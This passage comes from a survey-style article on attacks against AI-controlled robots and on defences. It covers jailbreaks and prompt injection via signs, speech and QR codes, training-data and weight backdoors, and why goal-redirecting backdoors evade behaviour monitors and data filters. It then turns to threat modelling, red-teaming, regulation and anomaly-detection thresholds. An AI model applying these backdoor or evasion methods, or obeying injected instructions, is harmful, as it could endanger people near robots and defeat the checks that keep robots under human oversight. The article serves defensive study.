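The voice attacks affected the two controllers very differently. With the instruction drowned out, OpenVLA-OFT still completed about 98% of the simulated Object tasks but only 10% of the Goal tasks. It had apparently learned to do without the instruction when the scene alone identified the task, as it does in the Object group but not in the Goal group. Yet OpenVLA-OFT was also more affected than the other controller by a false command to stay still. The researchers attribute this to a component that lets the instruction directly influence how the model processes images. A controller that follows its owner's instructions more closely may therefore also be easier for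 an attacker to command.

π0 mostly ignored the false command. Lu, Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised which movements belong to which scene and instruction. If it relied mainly on the scene, however, it should have coped well without an instruction, and it completed only about 27% of the simulated Object tasks that way. The reason for its resistance remains unclear.

As a defence, the researchers tried adversarial training, mixing simulated camera attacks into 30% of the training data. OpenVLA's average success rate under medium ultrasound blur then rose from almost zero to about 44%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68% to 97%. Against a projected image, OpenVLA improved only from 42% to 45%. The researchers reported that the training reduced performance in clean scenes by about 3%.

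They tested the retrained models only in simulation, against medium-strength attacks of the same six kinds they had used in training. The results therefore don't show whether the defence works against a new kind of interference or on the real arm. Training also can't restore information the camera never captured, such as the position of the cup when a laser has whited out the whole image.

### Harmful orders and misleading signs

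In many robots, a language model plans the task and other software carries out the steps. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and getting around the refusal is called jailbreaking. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboPAIR, which automates jailbreaking. One language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and other models score the answer on whether it is harmful and whether the robot could carry it out. The first model receives the scores and gets up to ten attempts. An earlier method for chatbots did not check whether the robot could act on the answer, and it often produced harmful text but no usable robot commands.

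The researchers tested RoboPAIR with three levels of access. For Dolphins, a self-driving model, the attacker had the full weights. For a wheeled Jackal robot that used GPT-4o as its planner, the attacker had partial knowledge of the system. The attacker could only talk to the third target, a commercial Unitree Go2 robot dog. The robots' models refused direct requests for harmful actions, such as delivering a bomb or colliding with people, but RoboPAIR often had a 100% success rate. The Jackal and the Go2 were real machines, while Dolphins produced driving plans for seven video clips.

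BadRobot, also from 2024, is another method for jailbreaking robots controlled by language models. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) lists it with RoboPAIR among the jailbreaks carried out on real robots. The paper also points out that jailbreaks are often designed to get past a model's filters and have little connection to the harm a particular robot could do. An attacker doesn't need to jailbreak a controller like OpenVLA, because it can't refuse and produces a movement for any instruction.

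In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person giving the robot orders. In a prompt injection, the owner gives an honest order, but someone else places text or speech in the robot's surroundings that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack using printed signs. The attacker cannot access the model's weights but knows the robot's task and standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. The target is a vision-language model that outputs a decision in words, such as whether to stop, which other software then acts on. The model must read signs to do its job, but nothing in the image reliably distinguishes useful text from an attacker's.

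Holding up a sign often isn't enough to mislead a robot. In one example, a driving system based on GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign urging it on, but it drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the same word. CHAI therefore varies both the wording and the appearance of a sign to find a combination that works. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes the wording as more important, though the researchers can't yet explain why the appearance sometimes decides the outcome.

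The attacks' highest success rates without a real robot were 95.5% for a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for a drone's emergency landing (UC Santa Cruz gives 68.1% for the landing). The drone tests used simulators, while the driving tests used photographs of real roads, so a success in driving meant a wrong decision about a picture, not a crash. On a small real car in a university corridor, printed signs succeeded in at least 87% of cases under the best conditions. The researchers now want to find ways to authenticate written instructions and check that they fit the robot's mission.

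These results don't carry over directly to VLAs that output only movements. In *Manipulation Facing Threats*, text placed in the simulated scene made OpenVLA fail more often and take longer, an effect comparable to that of patches and disturbed images. This suggests that the text confused the controller, but it doesn't show that OpenVLA read the text and obeyed it.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated prompt injection on a Unitree Go2 robot dog using only its standard camera and microphone. Two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model controlled the robot, according to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026). Phrases spoken nearby made it behave more aggressively, and a QR code in view instructed it to run up to a person and jump. The team did not need a password, altered firmware or the model's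 weights.

BT6 also describes cases in which the robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted commands because of what it had heard or seen earlier. The robot might therefore not respond when its owner shouts "stop", so a stop button that bypasses the language model would be safer. The Go2's firmware reportedly contains a command that switches off obstacle avoidance and a skill whose name refers to attacking people. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work on a commercial robot, but not how reliably.

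At the 2026 robotics conference IROS, researchers reported a laboratory demonstration in which a robot stabbed a toy human hand with a toy knife. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) identifies the method as MuTRAP, which Al Nahian and colleagues described in 2025. The robot was a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, not a humanoid.

MuTRAP is a backdoor attack on a language model that plans a robot's tasks. The attacker tampers with the training of a small add-on that adapts the model to the robot's job, and leaves the main model unchanged. Adding a chosen trigger word to an ordinary request then produces a harmful plan. The attacker doesn't need the main model's weights, but does need to supply the add-on's training data or carry out its training.

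Across seven language models, 97% to 100% of requests containing a trigger produced the harmful steps. These rates are for written plans, although Koetsier describes the near-perfect rate as applying to "various robot models". Al Nahian and colleagues showed that a real robot arm could carry out such a plan, but did not report how many times they tried. MuTRAP's trigger words work only if someone has tampered with the planner's training, which the spoken phrases and the QR code at Black Hat did not require.

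## Backdoors planted during training

MuTRAP plants a backdoor in a language model that writes plans. Researchers have also planted backdoors in VLAs, where the trigger is often an ordinary object in the camera's view and the backdoor produces a robot movement.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, define a successful backdoor by two conditions. In simplified form, these are

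$$\Pr(\text{normal behaviour} \mid \text{no trigger}) \ge 1-\sigma, \qquad \Pr(\text{attacker's behaviour} \mid \text{trigger}) \ge \gamma .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the highest error rate the attacker tolerates in normal use, and $\gamma$ is the lowest trigger success rate the attacker accepts. A buyer who tries the robot on everyday tasks can estimate $\sigma$ but learns nothing about $\gamma$.

A VLA learns a backdoor the same way it learns any other pattern in its training data, such as the link between the word "cup" and the movements that pick one up. Suppose a few training recordings contain a particular mug and show the arm performing a different action from the one instructed. The network reproduces the recordings best by performing that action when the mug is present and following the instruction when it is absent.

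### Where tampering can enter

A company that wants a VLA for its robot will often download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. It then fine-tunes the model by training it further on recordings of its own robot and tasks. It may add shared datasets or pay an outside service to run the training. At each step, the company relies on people it can't easily check.

An attacker who supplies recordings needs the least access. In GoBA, an attack by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, the attacker adds demonstrations to a dataset without knowing which model will be trained on it. The researchers point out that anyone who publishes a dataset or helps collect one could do this. The developer then unknowingly creates the backdoor by training on the data.

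*BadVLA* (2025) assumes a dishonest training service whose customer sees little of the process. The service can change both the data and the training objective, so it has much more control than someone who contributes recordings.

The attacker may also publish a backdoored checkpoint. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a model before its release but can't change it afterwards or see its users' data. A popular checkpoint could carry the same backdoor into many companies' robots.

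*AttackVLA* (2025) described all existing VLA backdoors as data poisoning, meaning tampering with training data. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attack that instead flips selected bits in the model's weights after training. The attacker wants the robot to fail when a chosen object is visible and to work normally when other, harmless objects are added to the scene. A developer could therefore end up with a backdoored robot even if nobody tampered with the training data or the training process.

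### Four attacks and their effects

*TMT* (2026), which presents a backdoor detector, shows three attacks on the same simulated task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects. With GoBA, it picks up and carries a "toxic box" instead. With DropVLA, it approaches the right object, but the gripper opens at the wrong moment. Zhou, Wei and colleagues developed a fourth attack, INFUSE, which makes the task fail as BadVLA does but is designed to survive later fine-tuning.

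The table gives results from the LIBERO simulator. The attacks had different aims, so the last column doesn't measure the same thing in every row.

| Attack | Controller | Share of recordings poisoned | Success rate without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | OpenVLA variants | Not applicable: attacker runs the training | 93–100% | Robot completes 0–5% of tasks |
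| GoBA | π0 | 10% | 95% | Robot reaches attacker's goal in 97% of rollouts |
| GoBA | OpenVLA | 10% | 80% | Robot reaches attacker's goal in 58% of rollouts |
| DropVLA | OpenVLA, fine-tuned with the OFT recipe | 0.31% | 99% of the clean model's rate | Gripper opens in 99% of valid rollouts |
| INFUSE, after clean fine-tuning | OpenVLA | Not applicable: attacker trains the base model | 92–98% | Robot completes 0–5% of tasks |

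BadVLA sharply changes the vision encoder's output when the trigger is in view. The rest of the network has learned only from normal output, so the robot's movements become incoherent. An unaltered model still completed at least 93% of the tasks with the same triggers in view, so the triggers alone don't cause this effect.

The BadVLA experiments also included two simpler poisoning methods, which left the model unable to complete any task, even without the trigger. But GoBA and DropVLA plant backdoors by poisoning only a small share of the training data, without control of the whole training process.

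With GoBA's trigger in view, π0 and OpenVLA both almost always failed at the owner's task, so the ordinary success rate can't distinguish between them. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues therefore recorded whether the robot ignored the attacker's goal, attempted it or achieved it. π0 nearly always achieved it, while OpenVLA tried and failed in about 37% of rollouts, for example by touching the box but failing to lift it. Poor grasping and lifting can thus limit this attack, although a failed attempt to grasp a dangerous object can also cause harm.

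In a separate GoBA test, reducing the share of malicious recordings from 10% to 2% lowered the rate at which the robot reached the attacker's goal from 85% to 67%. At 2%, each task had one malicious recording for every 50 clean ones. At 1%, the rate fell to 23% because only half the tasks had a malicious recording, and the backdoor worked only in those tasks.

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needed even less poisoned data: 0.31%, or roughly one of its 432 recordings. The attack, first called TabVLA, makes the gripper open when the trigger appears. The gripper usually opened within a hundredth of a second of simulated time, which leaves out the time a real computer needs to run the model.

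Xu and colleagues planted the backdoor using LIBERO's Spatial tasks and tested it on the Goal tasks without further training. It still worked in 96% of the rollouts in which the robot lifted an object. The backdoor transfers because it targets a single action, opening the gripper, and nearly every task that involves grasping also involves letting go. The harm depends on what the robot is holding and when the gripper opens. Dropping a cup from a centimetre above the table hardly matters, but dropping a pan of hot oil could injure someone.

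Besides these three kinds of effect, a survey by Li and colleagues includes backdoors that make the robot's movements drift gradually off course.

### Why retraining may not remove a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean recordings often weakens a backdoor but may not overwrite it. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues' tests, an OpenVLA model with the BadVLA backdoor completed 54% to 68% of tasks with the trigger after clean fine-tuning, compared with almost none in the original BadVLA experiments. The same model completed 76% to 96% without the trigger, so the trigger still reduced performance.

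This result conflicts with *BadVLA*'s claim that its backdoor is robust to fine-tuning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older attack was weak. They also planted it in a base model, whereas BadVLA's attacker normally controls the training for the customer's own task. Neither result is certain to apply to another developer's model.

INFUSE plants its backdoor in a VLA's vision and language parts, where it is more likely to survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed these parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle movement and joint readings. The researchers tested this explanation by planting the backdoor elsewhere. After fine-tuning, INFUSE averaged 95% on the attack score explained below, compared with 42% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model and 11% when they put it only in the parts that change most.

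INFUSE also worked on π0.5, though less consistently. After fine-tuning, π0.5 completed about 90% of tasks without the trigger and between 0% and 21% with it.

Two simple defences, compressing the camera images and adding noise to them, left INFUSE's score at 87% or higher. These methods can break a fragile pattern of pixels, but a mug is still recognisable in a slightly blurred picture. Resetting a fifth of the model's modules reduced the score only to 90%.

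### Evidence from real robots

Zhou, Wei and colleagues also tested INFUSE on a real Franka arm and reported an average attack score of 79.8%. Like BadVLA's developers, they calculate this score as

$$\text{ASR} = \min\!\left(1,\ \Big(1-\frac{B_{\text{trigger}}}{N_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{B_{\text{clean}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}\right),$$

where $B$ is the backdoored model's success rate and $N$ the normal model's, with and without the trigger. When the task was to knock an object over, the backdoored robot succeeded in 44% of attempts without the trigger and 8% with it. The normal robot succeeded in 46% and 45%. The score is therefore $(1-8/45)\times(44/46)$, or about 79%.

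Across the three tasks, the backdoored robot succeeded in only 28% of attempts without the trigger, much like the normal robot, and in about 5% with it. The trigger therefore changed the outcome of far fewer than 80% of attempts, despite the score near 80%. The drop in success is evidence that the backdoor survived fine-tuning and worked outside simulation. But because the robot failed most of the time anyway, these tests are a poor measure of how dangerous the attack would be on a dependable product.

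DropVLA was much weaker on hardware. Xu and colleagues poisoned 4% of the training recordings for a version of π0 that controlled a Franka arm, and the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. They give no rate of accidental drops for comparison. They attribute the weakness partly to the trigger shifting in the camera's view as the robot moves. In simulation, one version of the backdoor worked in 99.5% of rollouts when the trigger was in its usual place in the image, but in only 0.5% when it was in the centre.

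An earlier attack, TrojanRobot (2024), targets the robot's perception. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues describe it as an extra module in front of the model's vision encoder, so the attacker has to modify the model itself. They tested it on a real UR3e arm with 18 task instructions and control systems built on four vision-language models. The experiments show that a planted backdoor can affect a physical robot, but they provide little evidence about poisoned datasets, because an attacker who only contributes recordings can't add a module. An added module may also be easier to find than a change spread over billions of weights.

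GoBA's results come only from simulation, so they don't show that a poisoned dataset can make a real robot reliably pursue another goal. Still, π0's 97% in simulation is a good reason to take the possibility seriously.

### Why a redirected goal is hard to notice

A monitor that checks the arm's speed, smoothness and distance from obstacles might well detect BadVLA's incoherent movements. DropVLA is harder to detect this way because robots often open their grippers during normal work, but an engineer can write a rule about when opening is safe. Xu and colleagues suggest checking the robot's state and the forces on the gripper before allowing it to open.

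With GoBA, the arm approaches an object, grasps it, lifts it and puts it down. The movements look competent because the malicious recordings came from people carefully steering a simulated arm. Every movement would be correct if the owner had asked for the box, so a monitor that checks only the movements would find nothing wrong. To detect the attack, the monitor would also need access to the owner's request and a way to recognise that the robot is doing something else. That requires much of the same understanding of images and language that the VLA was supposed to provide.

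Checking the result would reveal that the soup isn't in the basket, but only after the robot has moved the box. The owner might also dismiss the failure as an ordinary mistake, because even a clean OpenVLA model fails at about a quarter of LIBERO tasks.

Filtering the training data runs into the same difficulty. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues tested a method that tried to find malicious recordings by grouping recordings by the arm's final position. It found all those in which the arm put an object in an unusual place. When the arm picked up the wrong object but put it in the usual place, the method's accuracy was 82.5%. A filter that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy, because 82.5% of the recordings were clean, so the method apparently missed every malicious one.

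The network's internal activity may show signs of a backdoor. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues found that a backdoored OpenVLA model shifted its attention from the soup to the trigger object, while a clean model did not. Their evidence is a few example images. A controller also naturally attends to whatever it is about to pick up, so a defender would still need to work out whether the owner had asked for that object.

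### What testing can miss

A tester who suspects a backdoor has to guess what activates it. According to Li and colleagues' survey, a trigger can be a phrase, a pattern in the image, a physical object or the robot's state, such as the position of its arm. The DropVLA results show that even a tester who guesses the right object may not activate the backdoor if the object is in the wrong place.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, November 2026) describes backdoors that activate only when several conditions hold at once. Testing each condition separately could miss such a backdoor. Suppose a tester has 50 objects, 20 phrases and 10 starting positions for the arm. Trying each one separately takes 80 rollouts, but trying every combination takes 10,000, or about a week of continuous operation at one minute per rollout. Even then, the trigger might include an object that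 isn't among the 50.

A tester can't rule out a backdoor this way, so it also matters where the model and its data came from. Xu and colleagues recommend tracking the source of each recording. They also suggest looking for rare or nearly duplicate recordings that contain an unusual number of safety-critical actions, such as opening the gripper at a dangerous moment. A single malicious recording among hundreds would still be easy to overlook, particularly if it showed a competent robot doing a plausible task.

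## Anticipating attacks before a robot is deployed

Nobody can test a robot against every object, phrase and network connection it might encounter, so its owner has to decide which attacks to prepare for. In threat modelling, a methodical way to do this, the owner lists the robot's components and asks who can reach each one, what they could change, what the robot could then physically do, and how the attack could be detected. The owner then ranks the possible attacks by likelihood and harm to decide what to fix first.

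A list of the places an attacker can reach should include more than the robot itself. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), a Robot Report article sponsored by the security firm VicOne, divides these places into the training pipeline, the surrounding software and networks, and what the robot perceives while it works.

### A threat model for a kitchen robot

Suppose a student residence installs a Universal Robots arm in its shared kitchen to load the dishwasher and hand people mugs of tea. The arm follows spoken instructions. Its VLA runs on a computer in the next room using LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source software for training and running robot models. The installer downloaded the model and fine-tuned it partly on shared recordings. The arm and the computer use the residents' Wi-Fi.

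Researchers have found serious flaws in both pieces of software. In April 2026 they disclosed that LeRobot's program for running models over a network accepted data from anyone who could connect, in a format that can carry hidden code. An intruder could take over the computer and use it to control the arm. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) rates the severity of this flaw, CVE-2026-25874, between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10. As of June, the developers had written a fix but had not yet included it in a stable release.

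The arm's own software, PolyScope 5, had a flaw (CVE-2026-8153), rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let an intruder run commands on the arm without logging in. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports that version 5.25.1 fixes it. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the owner has switched on a particular network service that the attacker can connect to. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it became public.

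The table assumes that the residence has installed neither fix.

| Component | Who can reach it? | What could they change? | What could the arm then do? | What would reveal it? | Likelihood / harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer running the VLA | Anyone on the Wi-Fi | The model, or the movements it sends | Throw hot tea at someone | Unfamiliar connections, programs or files | Medium / high |
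| Arm's own software | Anyone on the Wi-Fi, if the service is on | Commands and settings | Move as the intruder wishes | Unfamiliar connections or changed settings | Medium / high |
| Spoken instructions | Anyone in the kitchen | The task | Put a plastic bowl on a hot hob | Saved audio | High / medium |
| Downloaded model and shared recordings | Whoever published them | What the VLA has learned | Work normally until a trigger appears, then drop a hot drink | Odd recordings, but often nothing before the trigger appears | Low / high |
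| Camera and its connection | The camera's supplier, or someone on the Wi-Fi | The images that the VLA receives | Move a hot mug towards someone's face | A mismatch with a second camera | Low / high |
| Objects in view | Anyone in the kitchen | What the camera sees | Swing off course or miss the mug | Saved images | Low / medium |

These ratings are rough judgements about an imaginary kitchen. Real figures would be hard to get because VicOne counted only a little over 20 public security incidents and vulnerability disclosures for AI-driven machines in 18 months. The computer ranks above the arm's software because in June an owner could install a fix for the arm, but there was no stable fix for LeRobot.

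The table is useful if it changes what the residence does. Moving the arm and the computer to a separate network would keep residents' laptops away from both. Spoken instructions would then be the main concern, and the residence could address them by allowing only a short list of tasks. Some of the other attacks would be revealed only by saved audio or images, so the residence has to decide in advance whether to keep these recordings, and residents may reasonably object to being recorded while they make breakfast.

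A warehouse would need a different ranking because fewer strangers could talk to the arm, it might lift heavier objects, and dozens of arms might run the same model. Li and colleagues rate the potential consequences of failure as critical in industry and moderate to high in homes. Industrial robots also get more human supervision and are subject to more mature regulation.

### Measuring physical danger

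The harm ratings above are guesses, and the success rates in most attack studies don't do much to improve them. Even a robot that delivers the tea may have swung it past someone's face. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, therefore measure attacks by whether the robot breaks a safety rule. They base their rules on ISO/TS 15066, international guidance for robots that work alongside people. In simplified notation, the rules are

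$$\lVert x_{\text{hand}} - x_{\text{human}} \rVert > d, \qquad v_{\text{hand}} \le v_1 \ \text{ and } \ v_{\text{object}} \le v_2, \qquad C \cap F = \varnothing .$$

The first formula requires the robot's hand to stay at least a distance $d$ from any person while it holds a hazardous tool. Breaking this rule is a "critical" violation. The next formula limits the speed of the hand and of the objects it moves near people. Exceeding a limit, or letting go of an object too early, is "dangerous". The last formula requires that the set of things the robot touches, $C$, include nothing from a forbidden set $F$. Breaking this rule with nobody nearby is "risky", because the likely result is damage to property.

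Suppose one attack makes the kitchen arm freeze in 60 of 100 rollouts, and another makes it hand over the tea too fast in 20 of 100 without ever making it fail the task. The first attack looks much worse when measured by success rate, but the second looks worse when we count violations, which is closer to what a resident would care about.

Huang and colleagues built nine simulated scenarios, three for each level of harm (critical, dangerous and risky), and attacked two controllers, ACT and Baku, by altering their camera images. A long task has no single correct movement for each image, so they trained a separate model to pick a harmful target for every moment. On average, the attacks caused violations in 52% of critical, 67% of dangerous and 50% of risky cases. They also measured how smoothly the arm moved, because a sudden jerk is easier to notice or to block with a limit on acceleration.

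They argue that an attacker could alter the images inside a third-party camera, in the robot's memory, or on the way to a cloud server over public Wi-Fi. This is why the table for the kitchen robot lists the camera connection. Altering the images is harder than leaving a pattern on the counter, because the attacker has to keep changing them as the arm moves.

These rules are harder to apply in a real kitchen than in a simulator, where the person's exact position is always available. The owner would need to install sensors to locate people and choose the limits. A fixed distance is also crude, because a fast arm needs more room to stop than a slow one. Even so, the residence could write down a maximum speed for carrying a full mug and add the hob's controls to the forbidden list before any testing.

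### Attacks that a threat model might miss

A threat model contains only the attacks its author thought of, so it helps to compare it with a published list. Li and colleagues sort attacks by whether they happen during training or during use. Their survey includes several that the kitchen table doesn't spell out:

- Clean-Action hides brief pauses or tiny errors in training recordings. Each is harmless, but together they can ruin a long task.
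- AARONS moves objects that a mobile robot uses as landmarks, which can send it the wrong way without any hacking.
- FreezeVLA alters an image so that the robot stops and ignores later instructions. Stopping isn't always safe, for example if the arm is holding a pan over a flame.

Of the 17 safety benchmarks summarised in the survey, 15 run only in simulation. The two exceptions, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, test only jailbreaks, so none of the 17 covers printed patterns or backdoors on a real robot.

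Some benchmarks find dangerous behaviour without any clever attack. SafeAgentBench gave household tasks to eight systems that use language models to plan. The most cautious refused only 10% of the plainly hazardous requests, which included putting bread on a stove and turning the stove on. In AgentSafe, another simulated benchmark, many systems recognised hazards but failed to plan around them. Someone who wanted to misuse the kitchen arm might therefore only need to tell it aloud to do something dangerous.

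Robots can fail in unfamiliar scenes even without an attacker. VLATest automatically varied the lighting, camera position, objects and wording for seven VLAs. Their average success rate was 12.4% on the easiest of four tasks and 0.5% on the hardest. An owner should measure these ordinary failures first, or they will later be hard to tell apart from the effects of an attack.

A threat model needs to be reviewed after each update, because Li and colleagues warn that further training can make a safe controller unsafe without anyone noticing at first. It should also cover what happens if a whole fleet receives the same faulty model. The survey found no method that can guarantee safe behaviour throughout a rollout under every disturbance an attacker might cause.

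### What attack benchmarks measure

*AttackVLA* brings together six attacks on inputs and three backdoor attacks, and tests them on the same simulated LIBERO tasks. The table shows average results for some of these attacks. SpatialVLA is a VLA designed to use three-dimensional information, and π0-fast is a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens.

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
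|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA patch | Task fails | 100% | 39% | Not tested |
| TMA patch | Task fails | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| FreezeVLA image | Arm stays still | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| RoboGCG text | Arm stays still | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| BadVLA, triggered by a mug | Task fails | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| BackdoorVLA | Arm carries out the attacker's sequence | 75% | 52% | 48% |

Of the three models, OpenVLA was the easiest to attack through its inputs and π0-fast was the hardest. BadVLA's backdoor worked almost equally well on all three, so a developer choosing a model can evidently infer little about its resistance to tampered training from its resistance to adversarial patches.

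When any failed task counts as a successful attack, ordinary mistakes inflate the attack's measured success rate. SpatialVLA failed in 39% of rollouts with the UADA patch, but a SpatialVLA model with BackdoorVLA's backdoor failed just as often without the trigger, so the patch may have done almost nothing. The same problem affects the tests on a real Franka arm, where π0-fast failed in 42.5% of trials with a printed TMA patch in view and a backdoored π0-fast failed in 40% with no trigger present. *AttackVLA* acknowledges that ordinary failures make the results harder to interpret and calls for better measures.

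BackdoorVLA, the benchmark's own attack, has a stricter test because it succeeds only if the robot carries out a whole sequence of movements that the attacker chose. The researchers poisoned 4% of the training recordings and used an object and a phrase together as the trigger. In half of the trials, the real arm performed the attacker's sequence, such as putting fried chicken on a plate instead of in the bin. A robot would rarely complete the attacker's sequence by accident, so doing so is much better evidence of an attack than failing a task.

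Simple defences didn't help much. A language model that screened OpenVLA's instructions for triggers reduced BackdoorVLA's success rate from 75% to 55%. Adding a protective text to every instruction reduced it to zero, but also stopped the robot from doing its normal tasks.

These results show how easily someone could plant a backdoor in a certain type of model. They can't show whether the copy that the residence downloaded contains one, because the researchers planted their own backdoors and knew the triggers. If an unknown trigger appears in a fraction $p$ of test scenes, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ independent rollouts is

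$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

For a trigger that appears in one scene in 10,000, a thousand rollouts give a chance of only about 10%.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system as a real adversary would. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can change its approach after seeing how the robot reacts. VicOne organised a red-teaming exercise for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, using simulated copies of two small robots. The tasks covered prompt injection, poisoned models, misleading images, cloud services, the messages between a robot's programs, and firmware. Because the robots were simulated, a team could cause a collision without putting anyone at risk.

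In such a contest the organisers plant the weaknesses deliberately, so a win is weak evidence about the security of other robots. For the kitchen arm, a red team could instead work through the threat model and give each tester only the access listed in the table. One tester might get the Wi-Fi password, while another could only walk into the kitchen and talk. After trying their attacks in simulation, the testers could repeat the promising ones on the real arm, with cold water in the mugs and nobody within reach. They should record broken safety rules as well as failed tasks.

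If the team finds nothing, this shows that these testers failed with the time and access they had. That is useful evidence, particularly about the software and the spoken instructions, where the testers can see what they are attacking, but it is weak evidence about a hidden trigger.

### Looking up known flaws

Owners can look up some known weaknesses in public catalogues. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) presented an early catalogue of robot flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that someone can directly use to gain access to a system. The LeRobot and PolyScope flaws fit this definition, but a VLA's weakness to a printed pattern doesn't fit it well, because the attacker doesn't gain access to the system.

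The Robotic Hacking Community launched its newer database on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., an attacker could exploit 897 of the 1,134 vulnerabilities assessed in the database (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. These figures also cover drones and AI software.

VicOne helped to build the database, and according to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise the community's hacking village. The firm sells robot security products, so it benefits if robots look insecure. The counts may still be accurate, but they depend on which products researchers chose to examine. A robot with no entries may be secure or may never have been examined.

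The owner of the kitchen arm should search for public warnings about each component by name and version, including the camera and the software on the computer. They should repeat the search, because someone who installed LeRobot in March 2026 would have found no warning about a flaw disclosed in April.

### What the rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, a robot's control system must not create a dangerous situation even if a malicious outsider interferes with it. Like the question in the fourth column of the kitchen table, this requirement concerns what the machine could physically do after an attack.

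The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. A researcher's demonstration on their own robot wouldn't trigger this duty. Most other duties, such as selling products without known exploitable flaws and providing security updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals most directly with learned controllers. It requires suitable protection against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but only for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in its 2026 Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some kinds of system and 2 August 2028 for others. A manufacturer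 would first have to establish whether its robot counts as high-risk.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Its 2025 revision incorporated much of ISO/TS 15066 and added cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects safety. Li and colleagues conclude from the standards' requirements on force, speed and emergency stops that a vision-language-action (VLA) model can't be an industrial robot's only controller and has to work with certified safety systems that can override it.

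None of these four texts specifically requires a manufacturer to inspect a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues note that regulators generally assume they can verify and audit a machine's behaviour, which is difficult with a VLA, and call on researchers to develop models that record how they reach decisions. For now, a manufacturer would probably rely on tests, documentation and independent limits on the arm's movements, without explaining what the network computes.

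## Detecting anomalies from sensors, movements and stated plans

Testing before deployment will miss some attacks, so the owner also needs to detect them while the robot is working. Anomaly detection suits most owners because it requires recordings of normal operation but not of attacks.

### From normal rollouts to an alarm

Nearly all anomaly detectors work the same way. The defender records normal rollouts and uses some of them to build a score that is low in familiar situations and high in unusual ones. The defender then computes the score on the held-back rollouts and sets a threshold above most of the results. In use, any score above the threshold raises an alarm. Scores are usually lower on the rollouts used to build the detector, so a threshold based on those would cause too many false alarms.

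Suppose the student residence holds back ten normal rollouts of its kitchen arm and notes the highest score in each:

0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.58

With a threshold of 0.58, none of the ten would have raised an alarm, but a new normal rollout still could. If conditions haven't changed, the new rollout is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all eleven, so it has a one-in-eleven chance (9%) of scoring highest. Lowering the threshold to 0.41 doubles this to two in eleven. In general, if the threshold is the $k$-th highest of $n$ held-back scores, the expected false-alarm rate is at most

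$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

This is the simplest form of conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a predictable false-alarm rate. For a false-alarm rate of 1% per rollout, the owner needs at least 99 held-back rollouts.

The 0.58 score might come from a rollout in which a resident leaned into the picture. If the owner keeps that rollout, an attack that scores 0.5 will go unnoticed, but discarding it may make the alarm go off whenever someone leans in. *TMT* uses a more cautious rule for one of its scores. It takes the value that 99% of normal rollouts stay below and adds a margin that reflects how much normal scores vary. For the ten scores above, this gives a threshold slightly above 0.6.

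A single threshold can also be too crude, because scores tend to change over a rollout and are often lowest at the start. Some detectors therefore use a threshold that changes with time,

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t + b_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average normal score at time $t$ and $b_t$ is a margin. The defender makes the margin wide enough for a chosen share of normal rollouts to stay below the threshold from start to finish.

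The guaranteed false-alarm rate holds only while normal operating conditions stay the same, and a new tablecloth may be enough to change them. The rate also doesn't measure how many anomalies the detector catches, since even a useless score made of random numbers could have a 9% false-alarm rate.

### Unusual observations and uncertain movements

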